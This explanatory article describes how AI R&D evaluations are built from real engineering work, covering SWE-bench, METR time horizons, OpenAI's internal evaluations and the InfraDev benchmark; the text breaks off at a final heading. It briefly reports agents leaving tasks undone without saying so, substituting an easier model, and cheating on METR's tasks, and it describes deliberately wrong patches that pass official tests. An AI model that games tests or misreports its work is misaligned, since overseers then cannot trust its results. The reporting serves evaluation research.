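# Building AI research and development evaluations from frontier developers' real engineering work

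## What these evaluations measure and how they work

An AI research and development (AI R&D) evaluation measures how much of the work of building AI systems an AI can do by itself. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), want to measure this in their own new models. They can write new problems, or they can use work their engineers and researchers have already done, such as fixing a bug or rescuing a training run. When they use past work, the AI starts from the same point as the person did, and the developer checks whether it reaches as good a result. The score is the share of that work the AI can finish.

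The AI being evaluated is an agent, a language model that works in a loop. It reads files, runs commands and chooses its next step based on the results, without human direction between steps.

### From ticket to task

An invented example shows how ordinary work becomes a test. A team is training a language model on GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI, each of which has a fixed amount of memory. Every few hundred steps, the job pauses for a validation pass to measure the model's error on examples outside the training data. After the fourth pass, the job crashes. An engineer opens a ticket in the team's shared to-do list: "Training dies after 4th validation pass, out of memory. Smaller batches get through but it's slow."

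A colleague picks it up and spends most of an afternoon finding the cause. When a training program computes an error, it also keeps the intermediate results, which it normally uses to calculate how to adjust the model. Validation doesn't adjust the model, so they serve no purpose there. But the code stored every error in a list for plotting, with the intermediate results still attached, so memory use grew with each pass. Her six-line fix stops the program from keeping intermediate results during validation and stores each error as a bare number. She also adds a unit test, a small program that runs one piece of the code and checks the outcome. The test runs validation three times on a toy model and fails if memory use has grown.

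She submits all this as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase that shows every line added or removed. A second engineer reads it, asks for a clearer variable name and approves it. She then merges it, making her changes part of the code everyone uses, and closes the ticket.

The whole episode is called a work item, and the accepted pull request is a merged change. To turn a work item into an evaluation task, the evaluators restore a snapshot, which is the code just before the merge together with the libraries, data and tools of that day. They write a task prompt, which may be the ticket word for word or something fuller, and they hide the engineer's test from the agent. A harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs the model on the task and records what it does. When the agent stops, the evaluators run the hidden test on its version of the code. The engineer's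 own fix, called the reference change, proves that the task has a solution and gives graders something to compare the agent's work with.

Even in this small case, an agent could fix the memory problem by deleting the plotting list, which would break the plots, or with eighty tangled lines of code that no reviewer would accept. Engineers call a change mergeable if the people responsible for the codebase would accept it as it stands. Passing one test is weak evidence that a change is mergeable.

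### The SWE-bench recipe

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, worked out the basic procedure on open-source software, where the tickets (called issues) and pull requests are public on GitHub. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories, or codebases, and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. Then they ran the tests on each candidate before and after the fix, and threw out any task that would not install or run, or where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests collected.

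For each task, the model receives the issue text and the old codebase and returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The task counts as resolved only if the patch applies cleanly and every test passes. Some tests, such as the memory test in the example, failed before the real fix and must now pass. The others already passed and must still pass, so an agent that breaks the plots fails the task. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these tests of existing behavior.

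The typical reference change edits about 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000, and the issue describing the problem is about 195 words long. Much of the work is finding the right place to edit, but the best model of the time, Claude 2, still failed more than 90% of the tasks when it was shown where to look. It resolved 1.96% when a search program chose the files it read, 4.8% when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the real fix had changed, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the code outside the edited lines. The models tested wrote each patch in one attempt, without running anything, whereas an agent in a harness does its own searching and can test a fix before submitting it.

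The recipe spread because grading takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but its quality depends on the tests that came with each fix. In three out of five SWE-bench tasks, exactly one test distinguishes a fix from no fix, according to figures from Jimenez and colleagues. Other tests are too specific. In the memory example, a bad hidden test would call a helper function by the name the engineer gave it, which the agent has no way to guess. Overly specific tests, vague issues and environments that were hard to set up led OpenAI and the SWE-bench team to release a cleaned-up set, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024, according to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024). OpenAI later audited that set and found more faults.

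### Why developers look to their own work

Several developers have published safety frameworks, which set capability levels that require extra precautions. One capability they track is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's framework, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes this threshold as two conditions. The company must observe or expect capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than more computing power or other inputs. In a stock market filing in early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on an investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that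 evaluates AI systems. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

A set of tasks can measure how much of a company's work agents can take over, but not the company's rate of progress directly. Estimating that rate also requires estimating how much staff time the work used to take and what becomes the bottleneck once agents do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also acknowledges that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind the company's measures of activity.

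Evaluations such as OpenAI PRs, which OpenAI built from its own pull requests, are attractive mainly because their scores are easier to relate to the developer's real work. If an agent finishes 40% of a fair sample of last quarter's tickets, it could probably have finished about 40% of all that quarter's tickets. The same score on problems written by outsiders would support such an estimate only with further evidence that the problems resemble the developer's work.

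### Constructed tasks are running out

Constructed tasks have real advantages: their designers can set the difficulty, keep the answers private and pay people to attempt the same problems. The standard early example for AI research is METR's RE-Bench (2024), a suite of self-contained machine-learning engineering problems with clear scores. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined RE-Bench with another collection, HCAST, and 66 shorter tasks, and timed human experts on them. They proposed putting all the results on one scale, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

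To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's successes and failures. With t for the time a person needs and h for the horizon, the curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success and b sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If b were 1, the agent would succeed one time in five on tasks four times as long as its horizon, and four times in five on tasks a quarter as long.

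The fit needs tasks on both sides of h, including a good number that the agent fails, and those have become scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The suite soon ran short of hard tasks again. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the suite nearly saturated and noted that it had few long tasks and that the human times for these were often guessed rather than measured. In May 2026, METR added a warning to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

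In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on the extended suite, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But most of the human times behind those figures are now estimates, because timing a week-long task means paying an expert for a week, and preferably several experts, some of whom will fail.

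This matters less for the growth trend than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The suite therefore still shows that capabilities are growing and about how fast, but it is a poor tool for ranking two current models or for making the decision a safety framework needs, which is whether a model has passed a fixed threshold.

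A developer's own records can solve part of this problem. They contain jobs of every length, including some that took weeks, and each finished job comes with a result that colleagues accepted. Evaluators therefore don't have to invent problems or hire outsiders to show that they can be solved.

### Clean tasks and messy work

A second complaint about constructed tasks, which would apply even if the supply were endless, is that they leave out the past conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code that real work relies on. METR designs its tasks to need no background so that they are fair to both the agent and the person hired for comparison. It therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. A colleague who knows the project might need far less. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results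 dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of automatic.

OpenAI's internal figures are consistent with this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report under the same main title, estimated how often agents succeed at tasks the company's researchers actually assign them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, they completed 35%, up from 13%. The agents improved quickly but are still far from completing half of all week-long tasks.

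In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those on real work inside Google. These ratios are rough because the METR horizons are extrapolated and because the OpenAI figure doesn't count a task as a success if a person steps in, which people may do for reasons other than failure. But even if the gap were a tenth as large, a developer could not infer from METR's curve how much of its own work is automated.

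The OpenAI estimates also differ widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. An average score across such work therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks the evaluation's designers choose.

Tasks taken from real engineering work also leave out a large part of research, which is deciding which problems are worth solving. Somebody has already made that decision by the time a ticket exists. METR's update included a few tasks that require more of this kind of judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the results useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" where models a year earlier had been clearly below it. An evaluation made only of merged changes would miss this kind of work and so would probably overstate what the agents can do.

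### The steps of the job

1. Find the work items and list them. The full list is the sampling frame. Outsiders who cannot see a developer's code may use a public stand-in, an open-source repository with similar work.
2. Choose which items become tasks, by a rule, at random or from staff nominations.
3. Write the task prompts, supplying what the engineer knew and the ticket left out.
4. Rebuild the snapshot so that the old code runs.
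5. Grade the agent's result with hidden tests, against the reference change, or by asking reviewers whether it is mergeable.
6. Weight the tasks, for instance by the engineer time they took.
7. Guard against contamination, which inflates the score when a model has met the answer in training.
8. Decide between a retrospective evaluation, on finished work, and a prospective one, on new work that nobody has solved yet.
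9. Give outsiders a way to check the result.

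## Evaluations that developers have built from their own work

OpenAI publishes a system card for each major model, describing how it tested the model before release. Its 2026 cards include three evaluations built from its staff's past work. In Monorepo-Bench, an agent has to reproduce code changes from the company's internal codebase. In OpenAI-Proof Q&A, it has to explain problems that once delayed major projects, and in the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, it works on bugs from real research experiments.

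OpenAI uses the results to help decide whether a model has reached the High level of AI self-improvement in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a model at that level as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer".

### Interview questions came first

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published in December 2024, included no tests of AI research and development ability that used finished work from inside the company. The closest were 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems based on OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. The other tests were SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench, and a set of practical tasks such as starting a model server. OpenAI had made MLE-bench from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests.

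The o1 model did better on the interview problems than the earlier GPT-4o. But OpenAI cautioned that such problems take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. On the practical tasks, models sometimes passed the automatic checks, but when OpenAI inspected every passing run, it found that the model had left major parts of the job undone without saying so. In several runs, the agent used an easier language model than the one the instructions specified. OpenAI did not count any of these runs as passes.

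In 2025, OpenAI adopted a second version of its framework, which it first applied in the *o3 and o4 mini system card*. AI self-improvement, previously part of a broader category called model autonomy, became one of three categories the company tracks, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capability. By the time OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, it was also using two evaluations made from its own work, OpenAI PRs and OpenAI-Proof Q&A.

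### Reproducing a merged change

In the March 2026 card, Monorepo-Bench takes the place of OpenAI PRs. It is probably the same evaluation under a new name, or a close relative, since both use pull requests from OpenAI's own code. A monorepo is a single repository that holds the code of many projects. OpenAI describes three steps:

1. The evaluators restore the code to its state before the change and give the agent a prompt describing the required changes.
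2. The agent edits the files, using command-line tools and Python.
3. When it finishes, hidden unit tests check the result. The attempt succeeds only if every test for that task passes.

People write the prompts, the tests and some hints. OpenAI doesn't explain what the hints contain, when the agent sees them, or whether the tests are the ones engineers submitted with the original change or new ones for the evaluation. Writing new tests takes staff time for every task, but the writers can make sure the tests accept any working solution, including one that uses different names from the engineer's. OpenAI mentions only tests specific to the task, not older tests like the ones SWE-bench runs to check whether an agent has broken something else.

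The prompt probably matters more than the tests. In SWE-bench, the agent gets the issue as somebody originally wrote it, which for the crashing training job would be the bare ticket. A prompt "describing the required changes" could instead spell out the fix, revealing what the engineer spent most of her afternoon finding out and leaving only about six lines to write. An evaluation with prompts like this measures how well an agent implements a change that somebody has already worked out, which is a real part of engineering but a smaller part than resolving the whole ticket.

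OpenAI plots Monorepo-Bench scores in charts, and in both March and April 2026 it described the newest model as slightly better than the others it compared. OpenAI dropped the evaluation in July, in the card for GPT-5.6, because it was "becoming saturated", meaning that the best models' scores were getting too close to the maximum to show differences between them.

The evaluation built from merged changes saturated about four months before OpenAI released a model that it considered equal to a mid-career research engineer. That model was GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision that Astra was the first model it had deployed externally to reach the High level. The evaluation's tasks were either easier than a mid-career research engineer's job or covered too little of it, so a high score on them was not enough to show that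 a model had reached the High level.

### Problems that held up projects

OpenAI built OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 research and engineering bottlenecks it had faced. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day, and some had influenced the outcome of large training runs and launches. The evaluation is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each bottleneck took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve.

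The agent works in a container, an isolated computing environment, with access to the code as it was at the time and to files from the original runs, such as logs and experiment data. It has to find and explain the root cause of a problem, such as an unexpected drop in performance, a strange training metric, or a subtle mistake in the code. OpenAI reports pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, but doesn't explain who or what judges the answers, or how close an answer has to come to the true cause.

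The scores were very low. In March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 8.33%. In April, OpenAI compared three models in the card for GPT-5.5, and the best, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 5.8%. The newest model did not score highest in either month.

These figures must be averages over repeated attempts, because a single attempt at each of the 20 problems would give a multiple of 5%. Three attempts at each problem would make 60, and five successes in 60 is 8.33%. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex solved about 1.7 of the 20 problems per round and GPT-5.3-Codex about 1.2, a difference far too small to rank them. If the 20 problems were a random sample of all such bottlenecks, a score of 8.33% would be compatible with a true success rate from about 2% to 28%.

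In July, OpenAI dropped this evaluation too. It reviewed the problems and found that some could not be solved under the test conditions, which made the overall results harder to interpret. It didn't report how many were unsolvable. If half were, the highest possible score was 50%, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved about one in six of the solvable problems.

A problem that a team solved can easily become unsolvable as a test. The team could rerun the experiment with extra logging, or ask the person who had changed a setting the night before. An agent with a fixed set of old files may be unable to do either, and then even a skilled agent can't find the cause if nobody saved the deciding evidence. The reference answer shows that people found the cause, but not that the saved files are enough to find it again. Evaluators can check this by giving the same files to an engineer who wasn't involved, although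 this is expensive for problems that took a team more than a day.

### Bugs from research experiments

The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation also tests diagnosis, but on more ordinary problems. In April 2026, OpenAI described it as a set of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and slow down the testing of ideas. It also expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, since much of the work is searching through large amounts of information, which doesn't require building anything new.

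The evaluation includes six tasks about alignment auditing, the search for unwanted behavior in models. Without a hint about what to look for, the agent has to find misbehaving models or faulty training environments that OpenAI's researchers had already found in real experiments. This is unusual because most tasks made from past work begin after somebody has noticed a problem.

GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking. In July, the GPT-5.6 models Sol and Terra improved on it "meaningfully". OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra reported 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of 41 bugs. The 50.5% does not correspond to a whole number of bugs, and OpenAI calls only that figure a median. The two scores may therefore have been calculated differently, which makes the size of the increase uncertain. The September score is also imprecise because it is based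 on only 41 bugs. If the bugs were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 88%.

The standard for success also affects what the scores mean. In April, OpenAI used the same bugs to estimate how success depends on task length, based on "very rough estimates" of how long an experienced researcher would have needed. For this analysis, it counted any help that would get the user unstuck as a success, including a partial explanation of the cause. Even by this standard, the model was less reliable on longer tasks. The standard makes sense for an assistant, because a researcher who learns which file to look at may need only ten more minutes, but an agent working alone has no one to finish the job. If OpenAI used the same standard in September, some of the 32 successes may be partial explanations that a person would still have had to act on.

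The table lists the results that OpenAI states in the text of its 2026 cards. A dash means the card doesn't include the evaluation.

| Card | Monorepo-Bench | OpenAI-Proof Q&A, best model | Research debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March | GPT-5.4 Thinking slightly ahead | 8.33% (GPT-5.2-Codex) | – |
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5 slightly ahead | 5.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 50.5% (GPT-5.5, median) |
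| GPT-5.6, July | Dropped, becoming saturated | Dropped, some problems unsolvable | GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra ahead of GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | – | – | 78.05% (GPT-6 Astra) |

### How one model can get such different scores

In April, GPT-5.5 led on Monorepo-Bench, got about half of the research debugging evaluation right, and scored below 6% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. All three results are for the same model on evaluations from the same company, so the differences between them come from how OpenAI chose the work and turned it into tasks.

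The scores differ partly because the prompts give different amounts of information. On Monorepo-Bench, the agent is told what to change, while on OpenAI-Proof Q&A it sees only that something is wrong, and its whole task is to find out what to change. The difficulty of diagnosis can't fully explain the near-zero score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, though, because fixing research bugs also requires finding the cause, and GPT-5.5 succeeded at that task much more often.

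How the problems were selected explains more. OpenAI-Proof Q&A includes only problems that took a team more than a day, which excludes most of the problems OpenAI's staff solve. A model could therefore handle nine out of ten of the company's technical problems and still fail nearly all of the ones in this evaluation. Merged changes are selected in the opposite direction, because they exclude abandoned attempts.

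Feedback probably plays a part too. An agent that edits code can run it, read the error message and try again, but one that suspects a certain setting ruined a month-old training run usually can't repeat the run to check. It has to test its explanation against the logs, and a wrong explanation can fit most of them. Finally, some of the 20 problems were impossible to solve from the files provided, which lowered every model's score by the same unknown amount.

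Neither evaluation estimates the share of OpenAI's technical work that an agent can do. Merged changes cover routine work but leave out the diagnosis, and the 20 bottlenecks are rare by design. Each bottleneck held up a major project, so similar problems could still limit a company's progress even if it automated all of its routine changes.

### The suite that replaced them

Of the five evaluations in the July suite, which OpenAI used again in September, only the research debugging evaluation consists of work that staff had already finished. The other four are constructed tasks:

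- KernelGen 1P asks the agent to write kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic on AI chips, for OpenAI's own hardware and to make them faster than a baseline.
- NanoGPT gives it one GPU and asks it to train a small language model to a target score as quickly as possible.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one GPU to improve an open-source model on a benchmark.
- MLE-Bench Revised contains 72 machine-learning competitions, some of them from 2025 and 2026.

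A return to constructed tasks may seem odd when their designers are struggling to keep them hard enough. But these tasks have no single right answer and produce a score on a continuous scale. In NanoGPT, if the baseline program takes time t₀ to reach the target and the agent's version takes t, then

score = (t₀ − t) / t₀

with negative values counted as zero. An agent that halves the training time scores 0.5. The best human solution scores 0.72, and a perfect score would require training the model in no time at all. Hidden tests can only pass or fail a change, so once agents pass nearly all of them, the evaluation has nothing left to measure. A speed score still has room for improvement after the agent has overtaken every human competitor.

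The drawback is a weaker link to the company's real work. OpenAI notes that NanoGPT uses a small training setup and does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate frontier training runs. An improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 is easy to measure, but it doesn't show how much of anyone's job the model could do.

The 41 bugs relate most closely to that job, and OpenAI uses them when it applies its framework. In September, it wrote that GPT-6 Astra's score was still below its "indicative threshold" for High. That threshold must therefore be at least 33 of the 41 bugs. With so few tasks, one or two ambiguous grading decisions could move a model across it. For the November models, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI used to assess the High level from others it lists as "additional informational assessments".

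### What OpenAI discloses about the tasks

The next table shows what OpenAI has put into words about each evaluation in the cards from March to September 2026.

| | Monorepo-Bench | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Research debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Not stated | 20 | 41 |
| Rule for choosing them | Not stated | Delayed a major project by at least a day | Real bugs that took hours to days |
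| Human time per task | Not stated | More than a day for a team | Hours to days, from rough estimates |
| Condition for success | All hidden tests for the task pass | Correct diagnosis, judge not stated | Bug found and resolved, with partial help counted in one analysis |
| Margin of error | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The largest gap is that OpenAI doesn't report how many pull requests, bottlenecks or bugs it could have used, or how it chose among them. Without that, readers can't tell whether the 78% score on these 41 bugs would hold for OpenAI's research bugs in general. The set may be much harder than average if, for example, staff nominated the bugs they remembered best, or easier if the evaluators kept only bugs with complete logs and an easily checked answer.

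Adding margins of error would take almost no effort. In the same July card, OpenAI reports GPT-5.6 Sol's result on a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, as 95.0% ± 9.8%. The research debugging score needs a margin just as much, because it is based on 41 tasks and OpenAI compares it with a threshold.

None of the three has a measured human baseline, either. The human times are records or recollections of how long the original work took. They include time staff spent waiting for runs to finish, unless somebody subtracted it, and the people who did the work already knew the project. An outside engineer with the agent's files and no colleagues to ask might solve far fewer of the problems.

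OpenAI treats its capability results in general as lower bounds, because better prompting, further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more ability. But these evaluations also include hints, prompts that describe the solution and credit for partial explanations, which all raise the score above what the agent would achieve on the original ticket. A reader can't tell which effect is larger without seeing some of the tasks.

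*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, criticizes the GPT-5.5 card for including no outside evaluation of self-improvement, although several organizations had tested the model's biological and cybersecurity capabilities. The July card includes a review by METR. According to OpenAI's summary, METR ran its own time-horizon tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol, detected an unusually high rate of cheating and did not consider the resulting time horizon robust. METR instead relied on other evaluation results and on incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

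## Using open-source AI infrastructure in place of confidential code

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's evaluations, because the code, tickets and logs behind them are confidential. But they can build similar tasks from public substitutes, including three widely used open-source projects. Megatron-LM splits the training of a large model across many GPUs. vLLM runs finished models to answer users' requests. verl handles reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to score higher.

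*InfraDev* (Deng, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) presents 36 tasks made from merged changes to these three projects. GPT-6 Sol, the best of the six agents tested, completed 14.

### From 21,389 merged changes to 36 tasks

The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh and Tencent, started with all 21,389 pull requests that the three projects merged between January 2025 and September 2026. They kept those that changed at least 1,000 lines, added new tests and were still in place, then hand-picked those that concerned each project's core functions. This left 19 changes from Megatron-LM, 10 from vLLM and 7 from verl, or about one in 600 pull requests, compared with about one in forty for SWE-bench.

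Nineteen tasks add a feature, and 15 make existing code faster or reduce its memory use or communication. Only one fixes a bug, and one reorganizes code. The average reference change edits 1,818 lines in 17 files, while a typical SWE-bench fix edits about 33 lines. Twenty tasks need several GPUs to run.

The scores therefore measure performance on large additions to AI infrastructure. They are weak evidence about everyday maintenance, such as the six-line fix for the crashing training job, which was far too small to qualify.

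### Writing the tests and the prompt together

One of the verl tasks shows why Deng and colleagues did not rely on the engineers' own tests. In reinforcement learning, some GPUs generate answers with the current model while others update its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. After each update, the new weights have to reach the GPUs that generate answers. The merged code saves time by sending only the weights that have changed.

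An agent could ignore this saving and send every entry. The receiving GPUs would still end up with the right weights, so the patch would pass a test that only compares weights. Deng and colleagues added a test that counts the entries sent. It rejects a patch that sends 65,536 entries when only 655 have changed.

The engineers' tests often had gaps like this. In 24 of the 36 tasks, no test checked a numerical result. In 13 of the 15 performance tasks, no test checked that the change saved any time, memory or communication. Deng and colleagues used an AI agent to write the missing tests, which they call hidden probes, in a loop:

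1. The agent summarizes what the merged change promises to do.
2. It writes adversarial patches, which are deliberately wrong versions that pass the official tests but break a promise.
3. It writes probes that check the promises.
4. A program runs every probe. Each must pass three times in a row on the reference change. Each must also fail on the old code, on every adversarial patch, and on a "hollow" patch whose new functions only raise errors.
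5. The agent revises any probe or adversarial patch that fails the check, and the program runs the check again.

This check includes only one correct solution, the engineers' own, so a probe that is too specific could pass the check and later reject a good solution that works differently.

Stricter tests also need a fuller prompt, because an agent can't meet a requirement it hasn't been given. A second agent writes the prompt from the original description, the reference change, the tests and a list of what the probes check. The prompt must state every required behavior and name every function the tests call, but leave out algorithms, formulas and numerical constants. A program rejects drafts that omit a required name, and another agent rejects drafts that reveal part of the solution.

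Even so, the prompt gives the agent some design decisions that an engineer who starts with only a goal has to work out. Its template lists which files to change, what each new file is for, and the exact inputs of the functions under test.

### Results by model and type of work

Each agent had one attempt at each task, with up to 2.5 hours and a machine with eight GPUs. The two OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, and the four open-source models ran in the OpenCode harness. The table shows how many tasks each model solved. The last column shows how many it would have solved under the official tests alone.

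| Model | Training (19) | Serving (10) | Reinforcement learning (7) | All 36 | All 36, official tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 1 | 3 | 14 (38.9%) | 21 (58.3%) |
| HY4 preview | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 (36.1%) | 17 (47.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 (30.6%) | 18 (50.0%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 (30.6%) | 16 (44.4%) |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 11 (30.6%) | 16 (44.4%) |
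| GLM 5.3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 (25.0%) | 14 (38.9%) |

The six models made 216 submissions, of which 102 passed every official test. Of those 102, 33 (32%) failed the probes. The gap was largest on the reinforcement learning tasks, where 35 of 42 submissions passed the official tests but only 18 also passed the probes. A developer that relied on its engineers' tests could have concluded that agents had nearly mastered these tasks.

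The ranking of the models is much less certain. If the 36 tasks were a random sample of similar changes, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Sol would run from about 25% to 55%, which includes every other model's score. Luck also affects the results because each model had only one attempt per task. The time limit probably lowered some models' scores more than others'. GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 used about 137 of the 150 minutes on average, so many of their runs must have reached or nearly reached the limit. GPT-6 Sol averaged 44 minutes.

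### No tasks solved from the original descriptions

Deng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the 19 Megatron-LM tasks with the engineers' pull request descriptions in place of the rewritten prompts. Neither model solved any of the tasks when graded with the probes. With the rewritten prompts, GPT-6 Sol had solved 10 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had solved 8.

Engineers write these descriptions for reviewers who can see the code, so they have little reason to name every function that the tests call. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an agent that built the wrong thing from one that only gave its functions different names. A developer that reuses its own descriptions and tests without checking for this could mistake a fault in the evaluation for a lack of ability in the agent.

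### How the agents failed

Deng and colleagues analyzed the failed tests from the 180 submissions made by the five models other than GPT-6 Sol. The most common problem, found in 85 submissions, was code that didn't fit the program around it, for example because it crashed or passed on data in the wrong shape. In 35 submissions, the code mishandled something that has to persist between calls, such as a counter or a cache. In 15 of those, only the probes revealed the mistake, because the official tests usually checked the result of a single call.

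Another 51 submissions missed a required behavior, often only under particular conditions. Many of these failures involved CUDA graphs, which are recordings of GPU work that a program can replay to save time. A replay doesn't rerun the surrounding Python code, so values the code should update on every call stay the same. On the four tasks built around CUDA graphs, 60% of submissions contained an error that appeared only under particular conditions, compared with 15% on the other tasks.

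Wrong numbers were rarer, affecting 24 submissions. In all 24, the agent had used the wrong algorithm. None failed only because of lost numerical precision, which the researchers say is the harder problem for human engineers.

The agents tested their own work but seldom checked whether it saved memory, time or communication. In 103 runs that the researchers traced, fewer than 2% of the agents' 5,532 checks concerned any of these. Deng and colleagues turned these findings into written advice for agents, such as looking up every caller of a function before changing it and measuring memory use before and after the change. With the advice, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of the Megatron-LM tasks instead of 8. The two extra tasks could be luck, and the advice came partly from failures on the same tasks.

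### Sharing environments between tasks

Each task needs the library versions in use at the time of the original change, and the usual method is to build a separate Docker image (a packaged copy of a whole software environment) for every task. Docker can reuse the steps of an earlier build only up to the first step that differs. The 19 Megatron-LM changes span five months but use six versions of one NVIDIA library, and Docker must repeat all the later steps for each new version.

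Deng and colleagues instead put the libraries on a shared disk, where tasks with identical requirements use the same installation and other tasks reuse individual packages. All tasks also share one copy of each model and dataset. Storage fell from 80.7 to 34.8 GB for Megatron-LM and from 206.0 to 98.8 GB for vLLM, while build times fell by 13–14%. The storage saving grows with the number of tasks, from 17% with two Megatron-LM tasks to 57% with all 19.

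GPU time remains the larger expense. If an agent used the full time limit on every task, its 36 runs would take 720 GPU-hours, not counting grading time.

### Tasks that no engineer requested

Tran, Patel and colleagues (2026) also used public code in *MLOps-Bench*, but they didn't take their tasks from merged changes. They selected 31 machine-learning repositories and had a language model look for gaps in each, such as a prediction service that doesn't reject malformed input. The model then wrote a request to close the gap, a correct solution, a plausible but faulty solution, and tests to tell the two apart.

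This produced 212 tasks, of which the researchers used 25 for development and 187 for the evaluation. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 31.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 25.0% to 43.1%. It passed 68.7% of the individual tests, so many of its failed solutions were partly correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved 19.4% with Opus 4.6 and 16.5% with Sonnet 4.6.

Inventing tasks let Tran and colleagues cover each stage of running a machine-learning system about equally, from preparing data to monitoring predictions. It also helped because suitable merged changes are scarce. When two annotators examined 25 SWE-bench pull requests that software had labeled as machine-learning operations work, both agreed with the label for only 12. But no engineer had asked for the invented changes, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks can be more explicit and self-contained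 than real requests.

The repositories are also a poor match for a frontier developer's work. Seventeen of the 31 classify things or score risks, for example by predicting loan approvals or which customers will leave. Only two involve generative AI, and one of those generates images of handwritten digits. The best scores on MLOps-Bench and InfraDev are fairly close, but that means little because they come from different models doing very different work.

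### Two benchmarks of optimization work

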